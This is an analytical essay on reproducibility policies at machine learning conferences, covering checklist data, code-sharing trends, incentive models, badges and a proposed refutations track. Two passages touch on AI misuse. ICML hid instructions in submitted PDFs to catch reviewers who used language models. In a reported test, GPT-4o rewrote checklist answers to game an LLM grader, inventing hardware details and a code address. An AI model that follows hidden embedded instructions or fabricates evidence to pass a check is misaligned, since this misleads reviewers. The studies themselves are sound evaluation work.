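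An increase of at least 24 points in one year is large. Until then, the share of NeurIPS papers with open code had been growing by about five points a year, according to data that Coakley and colleagues collected with a language model. The policy may well have helped, particularly with company researchers, who seldom provided code at submission but mostly did by the final version. But there was no comparison group, and ICML reached 67 percent in the same year with a differently worded policy. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the program improved the quality of papers.

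Some of the figures also depend on what authors reported. At least one reviewer confirmed the code in only 71.5 percent of the submissions whose authors said they had provided it. If the unconfirmed papers had no code, the share of papers with code at submission was about 29 percent instead of 40. However, reviewers may have overlooked some code. They reported receiving code in 5,298 cases, looking at it in 2,255 and finding it useful in 1,315.

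The checklist answers are also hard to trust. For 36 percent of submissions, authors said that error bars did not apply to their results, but only 9 percent of submissions were mainly theoretical. Many of the other authors had presumably run each experiment only once or had not thought about variation. Ticking "not applicable" carried no automatic penalty, and only 34 percent of reviewers found the checklist useful for judging a paper.

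### What four conferences require in 2026

The rules are still mild. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete a checklist and, according to its checklist guidelines, rejects papers without one before review. But it only encourages authors to upload code, and reviewers don't have to read it. It also tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection. This is sensible in one way, because a penalty for "no" would tempt authors to answer "yes" falsely, but it also means that authors can share nothing and still comply fully if they say so.

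The NeurIPS code of ethics is formally stricter. It says authors should supply enough information for others to reproduce their results, and NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication for violations. But a written description may be enough, so it does not require authors to release code either.

ICML encourages authors to submit code and says it will take its availability into account, but lets reviewers decide whether to look at it. It automatically rejects papers whose main text exceeds eight pages and also rejects papers that reveal their authors' names, but it states no such penalty for missing code.

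Coakley and colleagues report that AAAI has had a checklist since 2021, and they mention no penalty for authors who answer "no". ICLR has suggested an optional reproducibility statement since 2022. It also encourages authors to submit code but does not require reviewers to read it.

Some conferences in other fields are stricter. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention that VLDB, a database conference, requires code. ASIACCS, a computer security conference, asks for code or a valid reason for withholding it, but nobody there evaluated the code in 2026.

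AI conferences can enforce a rule when they want to. ICML's *LLM Policy* lets the conference reject submissions from reviewers who misuse language models. ICML hid instructions in the submitted PDFs that would make a language model put particular phrases in a review, so that it could catch these reviewers. leimao, who oversaw reviews for the conference, mentions one paper that ICML rejected because its author had broken this policy while reviewing. Checking whether a link to code works would be much easier than detecting this misuse.

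### Whether checklists sped up documentation

Coakley and colleagues used their survey of conference papers to test whether checklists had made documentation improve faster. For each of seven documented items at each of five conferences, they fitted one straight line to the yearly percentages before the checklist and another to those after it. If checklists work, the second line should usually be steeper. They counted ICLR's optional statement as a checklist.

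Improvement was faster with checklists in 15 of the 35 cases. If each case were a coin toss, 15 or more would show faster improvement 84 percent of the time (p = 0.84), so this is no evidence that checklists accelerated the improvement. Most of the improvement seems to come from a wider movement toward open science that began years earlier.

Descriptions of hardware are the exception. The share of papers that include them rose faster at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS the increase went from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year. Naming a processor takes one sentence and reveals little to competitors, which may be why authors responded to this question more than to others.

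The test would miss some real effects because it measures only changes in the rate of increase. Suppose that 30, 35, 40 and 45 percent of papers share code in the four years before a checklist, and 60, 65, 70 and 75 percent in the four years after it. On the old trend, the fifth figure would have been 50 percent, so the checklist may have added ten points. But the share rises by five points a year in both periods, so the test would show no improvement. This could have happened at NeurIPS in 2019, when Pineau and colleagues found the large increase in code sharing. The trend in open code there was 5.0 points a year before and 4.9 after.

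The very small slowdown at NeurIPS counts against checklists as much as the change at ICLR, where growth in open code fell from 4.9 points a year to zero. Some items also had little room to improve, since 91 percent of papers already used open datasets by 2024.

The number of years of data also matters. NeurIPS has six years of data after its checklist, and five of its seven trends steepened. If each trend were equally likely to steepen or not, at least five would steepen 23 percent of the time. ICML has only two years of data for its second trend line, so the line just joins two points.

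The conference's form covers the item in only 26 of the 35 cases. The trend steepened in 12 of those 26 (46 percent) and in three of the other nine (33 percent). The higher share among covered items is consistent with checklists working, but the difference is far too small to show that they did.

A harder problem is that all five conferences had a checklist or statement at some point. Researchers often submit to several of these conferences, so someone who learned to document hardware for NeurIPS in 2019 would probably do the same for ICML in 2021, two years before ICML had its own checklist. In the test, this would count as improvement without a checklist. Authors who dislike a conference's rules may also submit elsewhere, which Coakley and colleagues say they could not control for.

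### The fall in shared code in 2025

Hicsonmez and colleagues have newer data and a stricter measure. They extracted the links from papers accepted from 2021 to 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. A language model picked the link most likely to lead to each paper's code. A program then tried to download the repository, and the model checked its contents.

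Far fewer papers count as having code under the stricter measure. At ICLR in 2024, the model found a likely code link in 86 percent of papers, the download worked for 65 percent, and 53 percent had code for training or testing the paper's model. Coakley and colleagues counted any paper that mentioned a link to code, which gave 69 percent of empirical papers across their five conferences in the same year.

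Hicsonmez and colleagues report that the share of papers with public code fell at all five conferences in 2025 and has been falling at CVPR and ICLR since 2023. The table gives percentages calculated from their counts. ICCV takes place every two years, so its earlier figures are for 2023.

| Conference | Any code, 2024 | Any code, 2025 | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
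| CVPR | 46% | 44% | 43% | 39% |
| ICCV | 48% (2023) | 41% | 46% (2023) | 35% |
| ICLR | 53% | 53% | 49% | 47% |
| ICML | 44% | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| NeurIPS | 51% | 49% | 47% | 36% |

Training code became less common at all five venues. But the share of papers with any code hardly changed at ICLR and ICML, so a general decline in code sharing is less clear than Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest.

Some of the decline may also be temporary. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked up citations in January 2026 and probably downloaded the code at around the same time. By then, researchers who published in 2021 had had years to release their code, while those who published at NeurIPS in December 2025 had had only weeks. The share of papers with training code fell by about 11 percentage points at both NeurIPS and ICCV, which took place in October, but by only one to five points at the three conferences held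 earlier in the year, as one would expect if many authors were late. But some authors never release their code, and Hicsonmez and colleagues say it is easy to find repositories that have promised code "soon" for more than a year.

The two studies agree quite well where they overlap. For ICLR from 2022 to 2024, Coakley and colleagues found no growth in open code, and the counts from Hicsonmez and colleagues show growth of 0.4 points a year. For ICML, both studies show growth of 1.4 points between 2023 and 2024. For NeurIPS, the first study shows growth of 4.9 points a year from 2019 to 2024, and the second shows 4.2 points a year from 2021 to 2024. The studies seem to conflict mainly because one covers a decade of growth ending in 2024, while the other includes 2025 and two computer vision conferences.

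The checklist itself may have distorted both measures. The number of NeurIPS papers without any web address fell from 684 in 2023 to two in 2024, most likely because the published PDFs now included the checklist, which links to the conference's code of ethics. In 2025 the model found a likely code link in 96 percent of NeurIPS papers, but about two in five of these links could not be downloaded as code. A language model that reads the whole PDF might also wrongly count a checklist answer as documentation in the paper, which could account for some of the rise in hardware descriptions at NeurIPS.

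Comparing links with usable code may be the best way to judge whether rules work, because an author can meet an expectation to share by adding a link, and many links lead to nothing useful. The 2019 policy brought the share of accepted NeurIPS papers that linked to code to 74.4 percent, but Hicsonmez and colleagues found usable repositories for only 38 percent of the papers from 2021. Their total includes theoretical papers, and some links will have stopped working since, but these factors probably don't explain the whole gap.

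### A language model that checks the checklist

Conferences could learn more from checklists if someone verified the answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a partial solution at NeurIPS 2024, where authors could volunteer to have the language model GPT-4 check their checklist before they submitted. For each of the 15 questions, the model received the author's answer, the explanation and the text of the paper, then marked the answer as fine or in need of work and suggested improvements. Reviewers did not see the results.

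Authors made 234 submissions, covering 184 different papers. About 70 percent of the 63 people who completed the later survey found the tool useful, and the same share planned to make changes. But of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 cited inaccuracy and 14 cited excessive strictness. In one case the tool mistook a thought experiment for a real one and asked for details of the setup. Every submission got between 8 and 13 requests for improvement, so a conference could hardly have used the marks to identify careless papers.

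The tool seems to have improved the checklists more than the papers. In 35 survey responses describing planned changes, 14 authors said they would write better explanations on the checklist, and six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing. Of 40 papers submitted to the tool twice, 39 had a new explanation for at least one answer, and more than half of the rewritten explanations were at least twice as long. Longer explanations may help readers find the right page, but they do not make experiments easier to reproduce.

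Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could cheat if a conference used the tool to judge papers. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the explanations without changing the papers, in up to three attempts with feedback from the tool. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. In some cases GPT-4o described hardware that the paper never mentioned, or made up a web address for the code, and the tool gave these answers full marks. The tool couldn't open links, so it couldn't check whether the code existed.

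A tool that reads the code, such as AuditOwl, would immediately catch an invented address. But Keita and Homan point out that an author who has made up results can still answer "yes" to every checklist question. A checklist assistant can check whether a paper reports error bars, but not whether they come from real runs.

### Stated rules and verified rules

A compulsory rule does little if nobody checks that authors follow it. The Journal of Money, Credit, and Banking required authors to share their data in an archive. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a 2006 study that found entries for only 68 of the 266 articles that needed one, or about 26 percent. The study's researchers could replicate 14 of 62 empirical studies.

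NeurIPS got code for a much larger share of its papers in 2019 than the economics journal did, without requiring any. The comparison is rough, because economists and computer scientists had different habits and the studies are 13 years apart. But it suggests that what researchers regard as normal can matter more than whether a rule is called mandatory. The journal could have avoided most of the problem with little effort by having an assistant check that each article had an entry in the archive before it went to print. Checking whether the files worked would have taken longer.

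Several computer security conferences have committees that test authors' artifacts. Keita and Homan cite a study of ten years of papers in which Olszewski and colleagues found that introducing these committees brought no statistically significant improvement in how many artifacts were available or worked. Authors with the most to hide can avoid the checks because, as Keita and Homan note, authors can usually decline them without penalty, and most checks happen after acceptance.

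Results were better at STAI-X, where authors had to resolve confirmed problems before publication. All ten teams with such problems changed their code. Ten teams at one small conference are weak evidence, and nobody knows how many would have made the changes if they had been asked rather than required to. Still, a mandatory check seems more promising than an unchecked form or an optional test.

### How a conference could test its own rules

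Goldberg and colleagues want randomized experiments to find out whether their assistant improves papers. A conference could test its rules in the same way, by assigning authors to one of three groups a year before the deadline, while they can still change how they run and record their experiments:

1. The first group is encouraged to share code and fills in no checklist.
2. The second group also fills in a checklist, which nobody verifies.
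3. The third group fills in the same checklist and knows that, before publication, someone will try to reproduce one main result from each accepted paper. The authors must explain or fix any failure, or give a good reason why nobody can attempt the check.

The organizers should assign whole research groups to each condition, because a student who has to prepare for a check will probably pass the habit on to colleagues. After acceptance, outsiders who don't know which rules applied would try to reproduce one result from each paper in a random sample drawn from all three conditions, using the files as the authors first supplied them. For some papers, they would also test the claim with new seeds and new data, so that a repeated mistake doesn't count as a success.

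Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the checklist alone, and comparing the last two would show what verification adds. The organizers would also have to count how many authors in each group took their work elsewhere, since a strict rule can look successful only because it drives careless authors away.

If the outsiders could reproduce 50 percent of the results under one rule and 60 percent under another, a trial with about 400 papers in each group would have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would need somewhat more papers if laboratories submitted several each. NeurIPS accepted about 5,300 papers in 2025, so a trial of 1,200 papers would include less than a quarter of them. The NeurIPS chairs already run randomized experiments on peer review every year, with approval from an ethics board, and ICML randomized part of its policy on reviewers' use of language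 models in 2026.

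## Whether rewards and penalties change what authors do

Where a conference only encourages sharing, the decision belongs to the author, who will probably share if she expects to gain more than she loses. She may gain citations and recognition, and avoid a penalty for withholding. She loses the time it takes to prepare the files, plus any head start they give her rivals. As a formula, she shares if

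C + R + pL > W + A

C is the value to an author of the extra citations that sharing brings, and R is the value of recognition such as a badge or prize. The probability of a penalty for not sharing is p, and L is her loss if penalized, so the expected penalty is pL. W is the work of preparing the artifacts, and A is the advantage sharing gives rivals.

The table applies this to a doctoral student and a company team. It gives each gain or loss in days of work, and all the numbers are invented.

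| | Doctoral student | Company team |
|---|---|---|
| Extra citations (C) | 4 | 2 |
| Recognition (R) | 1 | 1 |
| Expected penalty (pL), a 2% chance of losing 50 days | 1 | 1 |
| **Total gain from sharing** | **6** | **4** |
| Work of preparing artifacts (W) | 8 | 10 |
| Advantage to rivals (A) | 2 | 100 |
| **Total loss from sharing** | **10** | **110** |

Neither shares code, but the student is close to doing so. She would share if a tool cut her preparation from eight days to three, or if the recognition were worth six days to her instead of one. It might be worth that much if hiring committees began to count shared code.

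Neither change would persuade the company to share its code. Even if the conference were certain to reject papers without code, and the company valued publication at 50 days, it would gain only 53 days by sharing and lose 110, so it would give up the paper instead. It might share if it could wait until the code mattered less to competitors. If a year's delay cut the advantage to rivals from 100 days to 20, the threat of certain rejection would be enough, because the company would gain 53 days and lose 30. The original 2 percent chance of a penalty would still not be enough. But the conference would then have to enforce a promise after publishing the paper, when it has little power over the authors.

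### What researchers say holds them back

The model leaves out conscience, which seems to matter. The doctoral students whom Hrckova and colleagues interviewed typically published their code, out of reciprocity or concern about reproducibility. Only one of the 28 complained that other people's code was unavailable. The students were less willing to spend time documenting their own code. An author can post untidy files in an afternoon, so a small reward may be enough to get authors to post their files but not to make them usable.

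Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2024), in *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Transparency in Research*, surveyed 430 professors of engineering and social science in the United States and India. They emailed more than 8,000 professors, and about one in twenty answered. Those who did probably care more about the subject than their colleagues. The survey included computer scientists but was not specifically about AI.

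When asked why results fail to reproduce, 58 percent of the American respondents and 46 percent of the Indian respondents blamed pressure to publish, and more than half in each country blamed missing data. Some opponents of open science worried about the time it takes, and others about competition. One American sociologist said that code can take years to write and support several papers, so sharing it after the first gives away unfinished work. Some academics therefore fear rivals, as companies do, although their fear may fade once they have published the remaining papers.

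About three quarters of the professors in each country wanted changes to how research is published, the most popular reform on the list. Engineers considered changes to funding at least as important as changes to promotion. These answers show which reforms professors would welcome, but not whether those reforms would lead them to share more.

Semmelrock and colleagues match nine barriers to reproducibility with remedies. The table gives the main matches they discuss.

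| Barrier | Main remedies |
|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting | Guidelines and checklists |
| Exaggerated claims and a bias toward positive results | Preregistration |
| Limited access to code | Online hosting, containers, tools that track experiments |
| Limited access to data | Methods that protect privacy, standard datasets |
| Data leakage | Standard datasets, forms that explain how authors avoided leakage |
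| Biased data | Standard datasets, guidelines |
| Randomness in training | Fixed seeds, programs that avoid random steps |
| Different hardware and software | Online hosting, containers |
| Too little computing power | Online hosting of trained models |

They add that training and publication policies could help with all nine.

Most of these remedies make good practice easier, and those for code reduce W. AI agents may reduce it further, since Wang and colleagues used one to repair authors' code and write the instructions. This could be enough for the student. But Semmelrock and colleagues also mention intellectual property as a reason for withholding code, and none of the remedies they pair with code access addresses it. A container, for example, makes the program just as easy for a competitor to run as for a checker.

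Preregistration is the main remedy in the table that changes the reward. Semmelrock and colleagues describe a version in which reviewers judge the plan before the experiment and the journal publishes the result whether or not it is positive, so the author has less reason to exaggerate. They conclude that the deeper problem is cultural, because researchers often regard open research as extra effort that nobody rewards. Their examples show that the tools can work, but not that authors who have them share more.

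### Citations

Authors who share their code may already be rewarded with more citations. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that, at the five conferences they studied, papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it. They hope this will encourage authors to share, but acknowledge that it is only a correlation.

Papers with code could average more citations than papers without it even if releasing code had no effect on citations. Suppose half of all papers come from famous laboratories and average 40 citations each, while the other half average 10. If the famous laboratories release code for 80 percent of their papers and the others for 20 percent, papers with code will average 34 citations and papers without it 16.

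Popularity may also lead to sharing, because when a paper attracts attention, people ask for its code and the authors have more reason to tidy and release it. Hicsonmez and colleagues probably checked for code and citations at about the same time, so their data cannot show whether the code or the citations came first. The age of the papers is a less likely explanation. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, but at four of the five conferences a smaller share of papers had code in 2021 than in 2025.

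Chakravorti and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Raff that also found a positive correlation between available code and citations. Raff modeled how citations build up over time, which is fairer to recent papers than a simple total, but the analysis still compares different papers by different authors. A conference could better estimate the effect of sharing code by offering a randomly chosen half of its authors free help with preparing their code, then comparing the citations of the two halves.

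Sharing code plausibly benefits a paper's author, because other researchers can more easily build on a method, or compare their own with it, if they have the code. But the benefit is probably very uneven. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted how often code repositories acknowledge earlier ones, and found that the most acknowledged fifth received 81.5 percent of the acknowledgments. An ordinary paper would therefore probably gain less than the average.

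Even a real citation benefit would change authors' behavior only if they knew about it and cared enough. Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that the benefit is a sufficient incentive, because code sharing has stagnated. Citations matter least to a company that makes its money from the product.

### Badges and reproducibility reports

Badges, such as ACM's, are an inexpensive form of recognition. ICPR, a pattern recognition conference, has offered a badge for reproducible research since 2016. Special reviewers examine the code only after the conference has accepted the paper, so the badge cannot help the paper get accepted.

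According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) offers badges for sharing data, code or both, and for results that others have independently reproduced. It also publishes reproducibility reports, in which researchers present a public implementation of an earlier JAIR paper and test its results. Researchers who do this checking earn a publication, which most academics value much more than a badge.

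Chakravorti and colleagues write that badges have a measurable effect on open science, but they did not test this in their survey. One study they cite, a randomized trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, found that offering authors a badge made no noticeable difference to whether they shared data. Very few authors in either group shared data, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. AI researchers might also respond differently.

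Counting badges would not show whether they change what authors do, because the authors most likely to apply already have tidy files. In the invented example, a badge worth one extra day would leave the student three days short of sharing. It would hardly affect the company, and an author who suspected a mistake in her code would not apply. Hrckova and colleagues add that such schemes usually end with publication, and that nobody monitors whether the code keeps working.

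### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

The reproducibility challenge at NeurIPS 2019 was one edition of a project that Joelle Pineau started at ICLR in 2018. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) describes how the organizers have tried to make it worthwhile for researchers to check published results. Machine learning reviewers reward novelty, and someone who repeats another team's experiment usually has no new method or record score to offer.

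The University of Amsterdam built a course around the challenge. The early reports appeared in ReScience, a journal for reproductions, but in 2023 the organizers moved publication to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a more prestigious journal. They held their first separate conference at Princeton in 2025, and in 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track.

A study must first pass TMLR's ordinary review, and the organizers then check that it suits the track. Studies that confirm a result are as welcome as those that fail to, so nobody has to criticize a paper to get published. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* calls the arrangement an experiment. The papers will not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings, which may make them less valuable on a résumé. NeurIPS only "strongly recommended" that authors share their own code, even for this track.

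The track accepted 16 papers, which their authors are due to present in Sydney on December 10, 2026. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists them, including two discussed earlier. The AuditOwl study won the Best Paper Award, and the critique of min-p sampling by Schaeffer's team was one of two Outstanding Papers.

These awards go to people who check, whereas the model above concerns people who share. The two are connected because authors have more to fear from a false claim if someone is likely to test it. But such a test is very unlikely, because the 16 papers, judging by their titles, test only about 12 different papers or methods, two of them twice. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted about 12,500 papers in 2025 alone, so any one author's risk of being tested is at most about one in a thousand.

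More prestige has not brought more studies either. Reviewers assessed 84 reports in 2019, although the 2026 papers had to meet a higher standard. The challenge has persuaded some people, especially students, to do careful, publishable checks. It is unknown whether it has made the original authors more careful, and Hrckova and colleagues call the long-term effect of such challenges an open question. The challenge also offers little to someone without the time or computing power for a journal-length study.

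### Prizes and comparisons at CVPR

A prize could reward the original authors directly. A motion in June 2026 would have made best-paper awards at the computer vision conference CVPR depend on public code and weights. It does not seem to have taken effect, though the evidence is weak. The motion is missing from the *List of Approved TC Motions* kept by PAMI TC, the committee whose members vote on how CVPR should run, but the newest entries date from 2024. It is also missing from the summary of changes in CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines*, although award rules might appear elsewhere. Under those guidelines, CVPR will reject any paper without a statement on its use of language models.

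Such a rule would probably give most authors little incentive. CVPR received 16,092 submissions in 2026, according to its *Program Guide* (2026). If ten of them won prizes and each prize were worth 500 days of work, the average author would gain about a third of a day by qualifying. A famous laboratory with a 5 percent chance of winning would gain 25 days, still much less than the 110 days the invented company would lose. The rule might matter more as an example, since students learn what good research looks like partly from the papers that win.

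Members approved a related motion in 2024. Before then, a reviewer could ask authors to compare their method with a published one that had no public code, which might force them to reimplement it. The motion recommends that, from CVPR 2025, reviewers justify such a request if it affects the decision on the paper. It makes exceptions, such as when reimplementing a method from its description is normal practice. The vote appears to have been 1,149 to 111, the result listed for the first motion that year in the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2024 Voting Results* (2024).

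This may be a better incentive than a prize because it affects every paper that others might compare with their own. Authors who withhold their code can no longer count on reviewers to ask other researchers to compare with their work and cite it. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention that some researchers go further and never compare their methods with papers that lack code.

Code sharing at CVPR fell slightly in 2025, so the motion had no obvious immediate benefit. But authors would notice the lost citations only years later, and might never connect them with their decision not to share code. The most prominent companies can also avoid this penalty, because a reviewer can easily justify asking for a comparison with a model that holds the record on an important test.

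### Retractions

The most serious formal penalty for a published paper is retraction. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a retraction rate of 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000, for papers on AI and machine learning. If a retraction set an author back 500 days of work, the expected loss would be a quarter of a day per paper. The study also found that retracted papers are often still cited, in some cases up to eight times as much as before.

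Serious errors are probably more common than a low retraction rate suggests, given the data leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan documented and the faults that agents found in conference papers. But not every error justifies a retraction, and authors can correct many of them.

A more likely explanation is that conferences are badly equipped to correct the record. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that a journal has permanent editors who can retract a paper, while a conference's organizers largely disperse. They say that nobody can make authors withdraw an accepted paper, and that authors rarely do so voluntarily, even when they admit a mistake.

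NeurIPS can revoke a paper for violating its code of ethics, and CVPR members voted in 2015 to publish errata (short corrections to earlier papers). But the CVPR rule relies on authors to submit the corrections themselves, and an outsider who finds an error has no equivalent right.

Retraction also penalizes authors for being wrong, not for withholding materials.

### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want leading conferences to publish peer-reviewed criticism of earlier papers because, they argue, critics currently have only poor options. One researcher found that a widely noticed new optimizer had beaten a badly tuned baseline, but he published this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. A published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) has 2 percent as many citations as the original.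 At ICLR, where anyone can comment on a submission, an area chair rejected one paper after a critic said it had suppressed contrary evidence, but more senior organizers overruled the rejection and gave the paper a special presentation.

Schaeffer was the critic in the ICLR case, and the proposal acknowledges that such stories probably have another side. It also says it relies partly on anecdotes because little peer-reviewed evidence exists. This is reasonable for a proposal, but the stories don't measure how often conferences ignore valid criticism.

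The track would work as follows:

1. A critic submits a paper that challenges the central claims, methods or assumptions of earlier work, including the critic's own.
2. Reviewers judge whether the criticism is rigorous, substantial and constructive. They also consider how influential the original paper is.
3. The authors of the original paper get a chance to respond and take some part in the review.
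4. If the conference accepts the critique, it links it to the original paper so that readers of one can find the other.

The name is deliberately broader than "reproducibility", so that critics can also challenge the conclusions authors draw from reproducible results. For example, several papers predicted that models would degrade badly if developers trained each generation on the output of the last. These papers assumed that developers discard all earlier data, and later researchers did not dispute that models degrade in that case. But when the researchers kept the real data and added the synthetic data to it, the models degraded little or not at all.

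One objection is that main conference tracks already accept strong criticism, and a critique of reinforcement learning research won an award in 2021. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that many reviewers are indifferent to the paper being criticized and some have links to its authors. They also note that NeurIPS created a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, which had faced the same difficulty with ordinary reviewers.

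Others fear that the track would encourage petty or hostile attacks, or that the refutations would be wrong. The second fear is well founded. Schaeffer and colleagues describe critics who claimed that a defense against adversarial examples did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise the claim. Involving the original authors in the review should catch some of these mistakes, but it also gives them a chance to obstruct valid criticism.

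The new NeurIPS track meets part of the demand. Schaeffer and colleagues had released a critique of an ICLR 2025 paper as an example of what they wanted, and it appears to be the min-p critique that has now won an award. A critic with a similar result can therefore hope for more than a comment on a website, if the study fits the track's focus on reproducibility.

The claim that a refutations track would make authors more careful is so far supported only by argument. The track would mostly affect authors whose papers are influential, since reviewers would give more weight to criticism of those papers. That is a sensible use of critics' time, but most authors would have little to fear from it.

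It could also discourage sharing. The example critique relied partly on experiments with code that the original authors had shared. Suppose the student in the invented example has the tool that cuts her preparation to three days, so that she would gain six days by sharing and lose five. She estimates that critics have a 5 percent chance of finding a serious error if she shares and a 1 percent chance if she does not, and that she would lose 100 days to a public refutation. Sharing then raises her expected loss by four days, to nine, so she keeps the files to herself.

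A conference could avoid this by accepting critiques of papers whose claims nobody can test. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini making such a critique of InstaHide, a method for protecting private training data. Its inventors called it private without defining what they meant, so nobody could prove them wrong. A critic could object similarly when a company reports a record score without releasing the code or the model's outputs. Withholding them would then carry some risk of public criticism too, at least for companies that still want to publish.
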